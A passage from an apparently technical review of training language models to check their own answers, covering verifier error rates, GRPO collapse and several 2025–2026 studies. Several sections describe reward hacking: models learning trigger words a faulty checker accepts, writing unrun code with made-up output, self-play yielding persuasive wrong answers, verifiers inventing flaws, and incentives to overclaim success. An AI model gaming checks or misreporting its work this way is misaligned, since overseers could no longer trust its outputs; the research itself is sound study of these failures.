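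Two larger open-weight models did much better as separate verifiers. Command R7B reached 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500 with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, and 84.0% and 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. The exact gap to self-verification is unknown because the training lengths differed. But after 200 steps, GPT-OSS-120B had produced a ten-point gain and the frozen copy of the starting model had produced none, so the quality of the verifier matters.

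Checklist quality also matters. When the starting model, rather than DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists, training with GPT-OSS-20B reached only 75.1% after 200 steps. A model that wrote both its own checklists and its own verdicts might therefore do worse than the self-verifying runs in the table.

Self-judging has worked better elsewhere. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended tasks, including medical and scientific questions, and reports that the model did nearly as well when it was its own judge as when the judge was much larger. A small model's verdicts can evidently carry useful information, even if Command R7B learned nothing from its own.

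### When errors only weaken the reward

A verifier can make many mistakes and still train a model in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi set out the simplest case, in which errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of e+, and a right one earns 1 − e−. In a single formula:

expected reward = e+ + (1 − e+ − e−) × true reward

The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose GRPO samples eight solutions, two of them right. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 0.25, so right solutions score 0.75 above the average and wrong ones 0.25 below it. With an optimistic verifier that accepts 60% of wrong solutions (e+) and rejects 5% of right ones (e−), the expected average is about 0.69. Right solutions then score, on average, 0.26 above it and wrong ones 0.09 below it.

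Both distances are now 35% of their original size (1 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.35). Subtracting the group average removes the constant e+, so the errors shrink the signal without changing its direction. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the scale again. A pessimistic verifier with the two error rates swapped gives the same 35%.

The multiplier is Youden's index, introduced earlier as the distance from a coin flip. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that errors mostly slow training when the index is above zero, and that training stagnates or makes the model worse when it is zero or below. At the same index, false acceptances often do more damage than false rejections, which the formula doesn't predict. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With an index of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6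 when most were false acceptances.

The experiments with separate verifiers show that even a weak signal can be useful. Dash and colleagues measured error rates for verdicts on whole responses and on single requirements, and trained a model with each kind.

| Verifier and what it judges | e+ | e− | 1 − e+ − e− | IFEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, whole response | 34% | 52% | 0.14 | 80.8% |
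| GPT-OSS-20B, single requirements | 28% | 13% | 0.59 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, whole response | 29% | 45% | 0.26 | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, single requirements | 29% | 14% | 0.57 | 85.0% |

Even the weakest signal raised the score by about seven points, and an index of 0.26 worked as well as one of 0.57. The index for whole responses is probably too low, though, because some apparent false rejections were objections to content, which the labeling program doesn't check.

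The noise model does not explain always-yes collapse. If a verifier accepts everything, the multiplier is zero, so learning should stop and the score should level off. Instead, the score fell by 19 points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain the fall. If seven of eight solutions earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, the rejected solution gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4, so even a rare and arbitrary rejection causes a large update. A more general explanation is that the verifier's errors were not random.

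### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Random errors are unrelated to what an answer looks like, while systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, that a model can learn to produce or avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker with errors deliberately added to its verdicts. The table shows how often the trained models were right on the first attempt.

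| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

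Random errors lowered scores by 1.5 to 13.5 points, while systematic false acceptances lowered them by anywhere from 16 points to nearly the whole score. The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned a whole way of answering along with each word. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with it and then reasoned mostly correctly. Once every answer contained the word, every answer received the same reward and learning stopped. When the trigger was "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

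Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They used the true reward to score each output against the others for the same question, then averaged the scores of the outputs that contained the trigger. A positive value means that these outputs are better than average. They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, including these four.

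| Phrase the checker always accepts | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase associated with bad answers led the model to collapse and end up repeating its instructions. A rarer one disappeared before it did harm. Phrases associated with good answers spread and kept the model at a plateau.

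The checker's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm its errors will do. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, they halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the models did worse than when near misses on both sides were accepted. False rejections could be very common and still only delay learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the false rejection rate (e−) began near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

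A self-verifier is likely to make the dangerous kind of error because it tends to approve the model's most common mistakes. The trigger is therefore common from the start, and outputs that contain it are worse than average. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a phrase led to collapse under these conditions. The same process would explain why the IFEval score fell instead of leveling off, but this is an inference, because those experiments planted simple errors in a fixed checker for arithmetic.

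Using an oracle, the exact checker, at one step in ten was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

A lenient verifier does not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the tests for computer programs had natural gaps, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training. Nearly half of the reward given because of these gaps still went to programs with real bugs.

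A model can also find such errors without anyone planting them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained through self-play against a judge that had no reference answer. Its errors became more convincing, but its accuracy did not improve. A panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers that exploited the original judge, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

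The same judge rejected almost all of these answers when it first had to commit to its own answer. This seems to conflict with the medical image experiments, where models that solved a question again mostly repeated their mistake. The results may differ because self-play had shaped these errors to persuade a judge, so they were not errors the judge would have made by itself.

### Learning only from rejections

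If a model's rejections are reliable but its approvals are not, training can use the rejections alone. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* with two Qwen3 models on olympiad-level problems. They prompted each model to look for a concrete error that would change the answer, and to approve the solution if unsure. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

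| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers that were wrong | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Wrong answers that the model rejected | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted, e+ | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| Right answers rejected, e− | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Answers that were right before checking | 51% | 53% |

For the 4B model, a rejection raised the probability that an answer was wrong from 49% to 96%, but an approval raised the probability that it was right only from 51% to 54%. Both models were extremely optimistic, partly because they were prompted to be.

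The method samples 16 solutions per problem and makes the rejected ones less likely. If π is the current probability of a rejected solution and π₀ its probability under the original model, the penalty is

(2/β) × log[1 + (π/π₀)^β]

where β is a constant, set to 0.1. The push weakens as the solution becomes less likely than it was originally. Each problem's penalty is also multiplied by the share of its solutions that the verifier approved. If the verifier rejects all 16, the weight is zero, because moving away from every solution doesn't tell the model where to go. Approvals affect only this weight, and training never reinforces an approved solution directly.

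The gains on olympiad problems were small. The share of problems that the 4B model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 73.8% to 75.3%, compared with 74.4% when GRPO used the same verdicts as ordinary rewards. For the 8B model, it rose from 74.4% to 76.5%, slightly less than the 77.0% with GRPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the narrow margins to the small number of rejections. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, where simple tests caught 91% of wrong programs, the method raised the 4B model from 41.2% to 50.5%, compared with 43.8% for GRPO.

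These results come from the same problems the models trained on, though the models trained without the true answers. Counting success over 16 attempts also favors a model with varied solutions. With a single attempt on CodeContests, GRPO solved 37.2% of the problems and the rejection-only method 26.9%, barely above the original 25.0%. Learning from rejections seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve more than it improves the first attempt.

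GRPO did not cause a visible collapse here, although the verifiers had a Youden's index of only about 0.1. The training was much gentler than in *Soft-SVeRL*. It lasted at most 150 steps, used a learning rate one-tenth as high, and penalized the model for departing from its original behavior.

### Combining votes with verdicts

A model can also take its reward from agreement among its own answers and use its verdicts to decide which agreements to trust. The simplest version rewards every solution that reaches the most common answer. Early in training, this works better than one might expect, because many solutions get the correct reward even when the most common answer is wrong. If 30% of the solutions share a wrong answer, the other 70% get no reward, which is correct for most of them because they are wrong too. But training makes the answers more alike, and once 90% of the solutions share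 the wrong answer, 90% of the rewards are wrong.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoVerRL* that the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during Qwen3-1.7B's training. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model gives the same answer to every problem, and its self-assessed reward keeps rising as its accuracy falls.

The CoVerRL method adds self-verification in four steps:

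1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks up to eight solutions with that answer. Training skips the problem unless the model approves more than half of them.
3. The model earns rewards for giving the majority answer, for approving solutions that reach it, and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. It makes equal numbers of verdicts on the two kinds of solution.
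4. After each rejection, the model writes six revised solutions and earns a reward for each that reaches the majority answer.

During training, the share of wrong items that the filter removed rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded about 5% of right ones throughout. The false acceptance rate e+ therefore fell from 78% to about 50% with no rise in the false rejection rate e−, and d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.6. Unless the remaining errors had become easier to spot, the filter got better at telling right items from wrong ones rather than just becoming stricter.

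Across three models and four benchmarks, average final accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority voting alone. First answers improved by 2.7 to 3.8 points, and the rest of the gain came from self-correction. The verifiers remained optimistic on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math contest, Qwen2.5-7B got 14.6% of its first answers right, and its verdicts on its answers were right 58.8% of the time. Rejecting every answer would have been right about 85% of the time. If those verdicts were on the same first answers, e+, the share of wrong answers accepted, was between 31% and 48%.

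Most of the method's benefit came from learning to verify and correct rather than from cleaner rewards. On 500 competition problems, the full method brought Qwen3-1.7B to 71.9%. Omitting the filter lowered this only to 70.3%, while leaving verdicts out of the training lowered it to 64.6%, about the same as majority voting alone. An untrained verifier added nothing, as in the experiment with the frozen copy of Command R7B.

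Training on self-generated labels can also make a model overly pessimistic. Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, without balancing the two kinds of verdict. Llama 3.2 3B began rejecting nearly everything, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. They blame the imbalance, because solutions with the majority answer resemble each other while wrong ones vary widely. The two methods also used different forms of reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

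Their analysis suggests why balance might help. GRPO's push on each kind of verdict is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model approves. If the model approves 95% of the solutions labeled right and 60% of those labeled wrong, the values are 0.22 and 0.49. Training therefore pushes more than twice as hard on verdicts about wrong solutions, where the model is less reliable. But if the model approves nearly everything or nearly nothing, both values approach zero, so balanced examples can help prevent this collapse but can do little to reverse it.

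## Can training lower both errors at once?

Training can lower both errors at once if it rewards the model for each verdict that matches the true label. After such training, one model with 7 billion parameters rejected about 6% of its right answers and accepted about 24% of its wrong ones. However, the simplest version of this reward pushes the model toward leniency when most answers are right. Many studies report only overall accuracy or an F1 score, which can improve even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

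### Why the base rate matters

The method is simple when an answer key exists. The model writes a solution, a program checks its answer against the key, and the model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judgment earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the program and 0 if it doesn't. Because the label comes from outside the model, saying "yes" is no longer enough to earn the reward, as it was in the always-yes collapse.

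Averaged over many verdicts, this reward equals overall accuracy, so it favors leniency when most answers are right. Suppose 90% of answers are right, and a verifier has an e+ of 30% and an e− of 10%. Its verdicts are correct 88% of the time, while a verifier that accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time and gets a higher reward. If only half the answers were right, the first verifier would be correct 80% of the time and the second 50%. Accepting every answer gets a higher reward than using the first verifier when more than 87.5% of answers are right, and rejecting every answer does when fewer than 25% are.

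Training need not produce a verifier that approves every answer. The reward is highest when the verifier accepts every answer that is more likely right than wrong and rejects the rest, and the best cutoff for doing this depends on the base rate of right answers. The table shows the error rates at the best cutoff for different base rates, with the verifier's discrimination fixed at d′ = 1.8 and its scores for right and wrong answers assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

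| Answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted, e+ | Right answers rejected, e− | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5% | 33.2% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| 70% | 33.2% | 8.5% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 62.3% | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| 95% | 76.6% | 0.6% | 95.6% |

A model that learns to solve and check at the same time moves down this table as its answers improve. The reward then pushes it to accept more answers, even if its ability to spot errors has not changed. It also has fewer wrong answers to learn from, and the mistakes in those that remain tend to be subtler.

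### Balanced, weighted and fresh examples

One solution is to balance the training data. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in every batch of verification examples. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, keep all the solutions but give the rarer class more weight. If a batch contains N₁ right and N₀ wrong solutions, the weights are:

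weight of a right solution = (N₁ + N₀) / (2N₁)

weight of a wrong solution = (N₁ + N₀) / (2N₀)

With 900 right solutions and 100 wrong ones, each right solution has a weight of 0.56 and each wrong one a weight of 5, so the two classes count equally.

Either method moves the best cutoff to the neutral point in the table's 50% row. If 90% of the answers the verifier then checks are right, it makes more errors overall than the lenient verifier in the 90% row. But 97.6% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 93.4% for the lenient verifier.

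Even when the totals are balanced, a verifier can still learn to recognize hard problems instead of finding errors. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, therefore removed problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Training without this filter gave lower accuracy, and the gap grew as training went on. Chen and colleagues removed only the problems whose answers were all wrong, so their verifier could still learn to accept an answer because the problem looked easy.

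The verification examples should also come from the current version of the model. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu et al.) describes RISE, which trains a model on its latest solutions and on its verdicts about them in the same update. Liu and colleagues compared it with a version that took its verification examples from another model, already trained only to solve problems. The two versions solved problems about equally well, but the one with the older examples was much less accurate at checking its own answers. This is probably because a model's mistakes change during training, so old examples teach it to find errors it no longer makes.

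### Keeping the verdict's reward separate

Early work on self-correction trained models to write a second answer without stating whether the first was correct. SCoRe (Kumar et al., ICLR 2025) addressed a failure of this approach. When reinforcement learning rewarded both answers directly, models learned to leave the first answer almost unchanged. If keeping an answer counts as accepting it, these models had become extremely optimistic.

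SCoRe first trains the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first answers close to the original model's, then trains both together. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *PAG* that this only partly prevented the collapse. In their method, the model checks its first answer in writing and revises it only if it judges the answer wrong. Each answer and each verdict receives a separate reward of 1 or 0.

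The table shows how the models judged their own answers on 500 competition problems.

| Model and training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no further training | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCoRe | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PAG | 91.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 57.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe | 74.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAG | 94.2% | 76.4% |

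At face value, PAG lowered the larger model's e− from 42.2% to 5.8% and its e+ from 85.7% to 23.6%. But the untrained models' two error rates add up to 128% and 143%, and those of the smaller model after SCoRe add up to 185%, while random guessing would give 100%. Probably, the models often gave no readable verdict and the scoring counted this as an error in both classes. It is unlikely that they could tell right from wrong and consistently said the opposite.

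Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to give a verdict at all. For example, if 60% of the untrained 7B model's verdicts in each class were readable, the readable ones had an e− of about 4% and an e+ of about 76%. In that case, training lowered only e+, although d′ still rose from about 1.1 to 2.3.

The rates after training are more informative, giving a d′ of 1.8 for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one, with a moderate lean towards acceptance (c of about −0.5 and −0.4). The model that Xiong and colleagues trained with PPO on final answers had a similar d′ of 2.1 on the same test, but a much stronger lean (c = −1.13). The two groups started from different models, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that rewarding verdicts may reduce a verifier's lean as much as it improves its discrimination.

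Jiang and colleagues also found that the verdict must not receive credit for what happens after it. When they let rewards from the second answer flow back to the verdict, the model began to call every answer wrong. The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p, and a second one would be right with probability s. Accepting earns p on average. Rejecting earns 1 − p for the verdict and another s for the second answer, so it pays more whenever

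s > 2p − 1

If the second answer is as likely to be right as the first, the model gets more reward by rejecting the first for any p below 100%, even when it is nearly sure that answer is right. Crediting each verdict only with its own reward prevented the collapse.

PAG's better verdicts did not lead to larger gains from revision. Across four mathematics tests, revision raised the 7B model's accuracy from 36.3% to 38.3% with PAG and from 34.8% to 37.4% with SCoRe. PAG's final accuracy was higher because its first answers were better.

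### What overall accuracy can show

Most other studies of verdict-matching rewards report one accuracy figure for all verdicts. That figure shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent only if it is higher than the model would score by calling every answer right when most are right, or every answer wrong when most are wrong. The table compares these two scores for RISE with Qwen2.5-7B. The fourth column is for a model that Liu and colleagues trained only on problem-solving.

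| Test | Answers right, RISE | Best fixed verdict | Verdict accuracy, trained to solve only | Verdict accuracy, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 63.3% | 41.6% | 65.9% |
| Minerva Math | 34.6% | 65.4% | 37.3% | 48.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% |

On every test, the verdict accuracy of the model trained only to solve was within ten points of the share of its answers that were right. That is what we would expect from a verifier that accepts nearly everything. RISE clearly beats the best fixed verdict on MATH500 and AMC 2023, so its verdicts there do separate right answers from wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it does worse than constant rejection would. (The fixed-verdict figures for the harder tests are upper limits, because RISE also requires the verdict to say whether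 a wrong answer was in the required format.)

When one class is much larger than the other, overall accuracy also limits the larger class's error rate. Even if the RISE-trained model accepted every right answer on AIME 2024, it must have rejected at least 71% of the wrong ones, so e+ was at most 29%, but e− could have had any value. RISE evidently made the model much less optimistic on this test, but may also have made it reject more right answers.

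A verifier can become more accurate without getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If 75% of answers are correct, the verifier in the first table could go from 76% to 85% accuracy just by moving its cutoff from near-constant approval to the best position. The improvement on MATH500 is no larger than this 9-point gain.

Some of RISE's other results suggest better checking. When its models used words such as "verify" or "recheck" while solving a problem, their answers were right 1.7 to 6.5 points more often than those of models trained only to solve. In one example, a model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model trained only to solve accepted 222 after checking that it was divisible by 2 and 3. The RISE model also checked for a final zero and correctly answered 2220.

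Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, likewise train solving and checking in one process. They found that general-purpose reward models added little to a model already trained on specific reasoning tasks, because its answers differed from those the reward models had learned to score. They report that a model trained to check itself gives better answers and gains more from repeated sampling. Its verdicts are therefore useful, but we can't tell from these gains how much is due to better discrimination between right and wrong answers and how much to a change in the model's lean toward accepting or rejecting.

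Shi and Jin trained Heimdall to judge other models' solutions, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and both of its error rates were low on AIME 2025. The model that wrote most of the solutions got 54.2% right, and a majority vote over Heimdall's repeated verdicts was correct about 96% of the time. If all the mistakes were false acceptances, e+ would be at most 8.7%, and if all were false rejections, e− would be at most 7.4%.

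Heimdall's single-verdict accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. Shi and Jin attribute the fast early gains to small adjustments, which could include a better cutoff. Later gains were slower and came with longer responses, which is consistent with the model learning to check more thoroughly.

Heimdall is a separate verifier, so these figures don't show how well a model can judge its own answers. It was also trained only on problems with a single final answer, but in a small test with proofs, it accepted both correct proofs and found fault with seven of the eight flawed ones.

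### A score from the last token

Writing out a verdict takes time, and the models in *LaSeR* avoid this. When the model finishes a solution, the method reads the probability it gives to a special token that it otherwise never uses, and converts it into a score. For the 7B models, the formula is:

score = 0.1 × (log p + 23)

Before training, the log-probability of this token is close to −23 whatever the solution, so the score is about 0. Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between the score and the true label, which is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 1 requires a log-probability of only −13, a probability of about two in a million. The token therefore almost never appears in the output, and training it hardly interferes with problem-solving.

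The formula comes from a standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the optimal model, an output's log-probability rises in proportion to its reward, apart from a correction that is the same for all outputs. This correction is usually hard to calculate, but here it is close to zero because the chosen token is so improbable.

A solution passes if its score is above 0.5. Yang and colleagues report balanced F1, averaged over three mathematics tests for the smallest model and five for the others.

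| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 15.7% | 51.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 49.2% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 43.3% | 38.8% | 77.6% |

A harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so a balanced F1 of 79.6% means that e+ and e− add up to at most 41%. The trained models can clearly tell right solutions from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored about as well as a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model, which reached 80.0% on the same solutions.

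The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because a change of lean alone could produce an improvement as large as Open-Reasoner-Zero's. In the first table, the verifier's balanced F1 is 38% with the cutoff for a 95% base rate and 82% with the neutral cutoff, although its d′ is the same in both cases. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with a change in how verdicts are obtained, since the other models wrote theirs out in reply to a prompt. Comparing the last-token scores of right and wrong solutions at many cutoffs would separate discrimination from lean.

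The method worked less well outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, balanced F1 stayed between 65% and 70% during training. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because the model was weaker on these questions and the labels came from another small language model that also made mistakes.

### Solving again or checking the answer

How a model checks its work also affects both error rates. In *S2R*, Ma and colleagues compared two styles of verification. In "problem-solving" verification, the model solves the problem again and compares the results. In "confirmative" verification, it tests the answer without re-solving the problem, for instance by checking whether the answer fits the given conditions. The table shows error rates calculated from the verdicts on first answers to MATH500 problems.

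| Model and style | e− | e+ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, problem-solving | 12.7% | 33.0% | 1.6 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, confirmative | 22.7% | 21.8% | 1.5 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2-7B, problem-solving | 9.8% | 32.6% | 1.7 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2-7B, confirmative | 23.8% | 30.0% | 1.2 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problem-solving | 8.8% | 43.3% | 1.5 | −0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, confirmative | 17.2% | 32.0% | 1.4 | −0.24 |

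Ma and colleagues chose the confirmative style because its verdicts were more balanced. They suggest that the preceding solution influences these checks less because the model looks at the problem from another angle. But the confirmative checks were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and with Qwen2-7B they were clearly worse. Changing the cutoff for accepting an answer might have made the verdicts more balanced without weakening the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

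The confirmative checks also seem to have become less reliable after the first answer. For all three models, they were less accurate over all verdicts than on both right first answers and wrong ones, so the later verdicts must have been less accurate.

Reinforcement learning then improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's checking, even when the reward depended only on the final answer. The model caught a larger share of its wrong answers and less often changed a right answer into a wrong one. By contrast, Yu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues found that final-answer rewards shifted models towards acceptance. Ma and colleagues say their model improved because it stops as soon as it accepts an answer, so missing an error directly loses it the reward. However, Xiong and colleagues' model also stopped once it accepted an answer, so this can't fully explain the difference.

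### Are the reported flaws real?

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so a model can give the correct verdict for a bad reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to match the scores mathematicians gave proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. They noticed that the verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported.

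They therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product of two parts, one for the score and one for the quality of the criticism. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier's ratings were used both to train the verifier and to measure this improvement, so an independent rating by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

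The model that writes the proofs must also assess them honestly. The verifier's score for the proof accounts for 76% of its reward, and the self-assessment accounts for 24%. The table shows the model's reward when its output has the right format and the criticism is sound.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
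| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model therefore gets more reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming success, and far more for fixing the proof. But a model that is 70% sure its proof is complete and 30% sure it is worthless maximizes its expected reward by giving itself full marks. This situation will become more common as the model's proofs improve.

To keep the verifier improving as proofs became harder to judge, Shao and colleagues automated the labeling:

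1. The verifier analyzes each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a flaw, and a majority of these checks must confirm the flaw.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no flaw survives, it counts as complete. Unclear cases go to a person or are left out.

This procedure resembles the any-objection rule described earlier, but the meta-verifier screens out false objections, so it can in principle reduce both errors. It still gives a false label of "complete" when the verifier misses a flaw every time. Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels in their last two rounds of training and report that these agreed well with expert judgment.

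The finished model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three contests, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts' grading. Its proofs for those 20 passed all 64 of its own checks, and it usually found the real flaws in its other proofs. These results suggest that a model can distinguish correct proofs from flawed ones well when it can check each proof many times, but they don't give either error rate for a single check.

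### Does learning to check improve solving?

Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps, rewarding correct verdicts but not correct solutions. They compared these models with others trained in the usual way on final answers. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to check |
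|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training models to check answers gave about the same accuracy with much shorter responses. This may be because checking an answer often involves solving the problem, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards correct solving.

Matching ordinary training may be an easy standard to meet, though. When the 1.5B model answered by majority vote, ordinary training raised its MATH500 score only from 52.2% to 54.2%, and training to check raised it to 55.2%. On the 2025 AIME contest, the 7B model did clearly worse with training to check (11.7%) than with training to solve (18.1%).

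A more direct test examined whether the models notice mistakes in the middle of a solution. GPT-4.1 inserted errors into the first steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, and the 7B models had to continue from there. The model trained to check reached the right answer more often than the original model and the one trained to solve, which hardly improved on the original. This is good evidence that the model trained to check missed fewer errors, but every solution in the test began with errors, so the results can't show whether it also rejected more correct steps.

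In the other direction, the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues had each model judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and report overall accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems did little to improve the smallest model's checking and made the 3B model's worse, which supports the paper's claim that better solving doesn't bring better checking. But it helped the 7B model's checking almost as much as learning to check did. The models checked solutions written by another model, so this is not a test of self-verification. The smallest model's 17-point gain from learning to check could also come largely from a shift toward accepting or rejecting more solutions overall.

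Combining training on solving and checking worked best when the two alternated in separate periods, which brought the 7B model to 40.3% on the six mathematics tests. Mixing both tasks in every update, as RISE does, brought it to 37.2%, lower than its score when trained only to solve.
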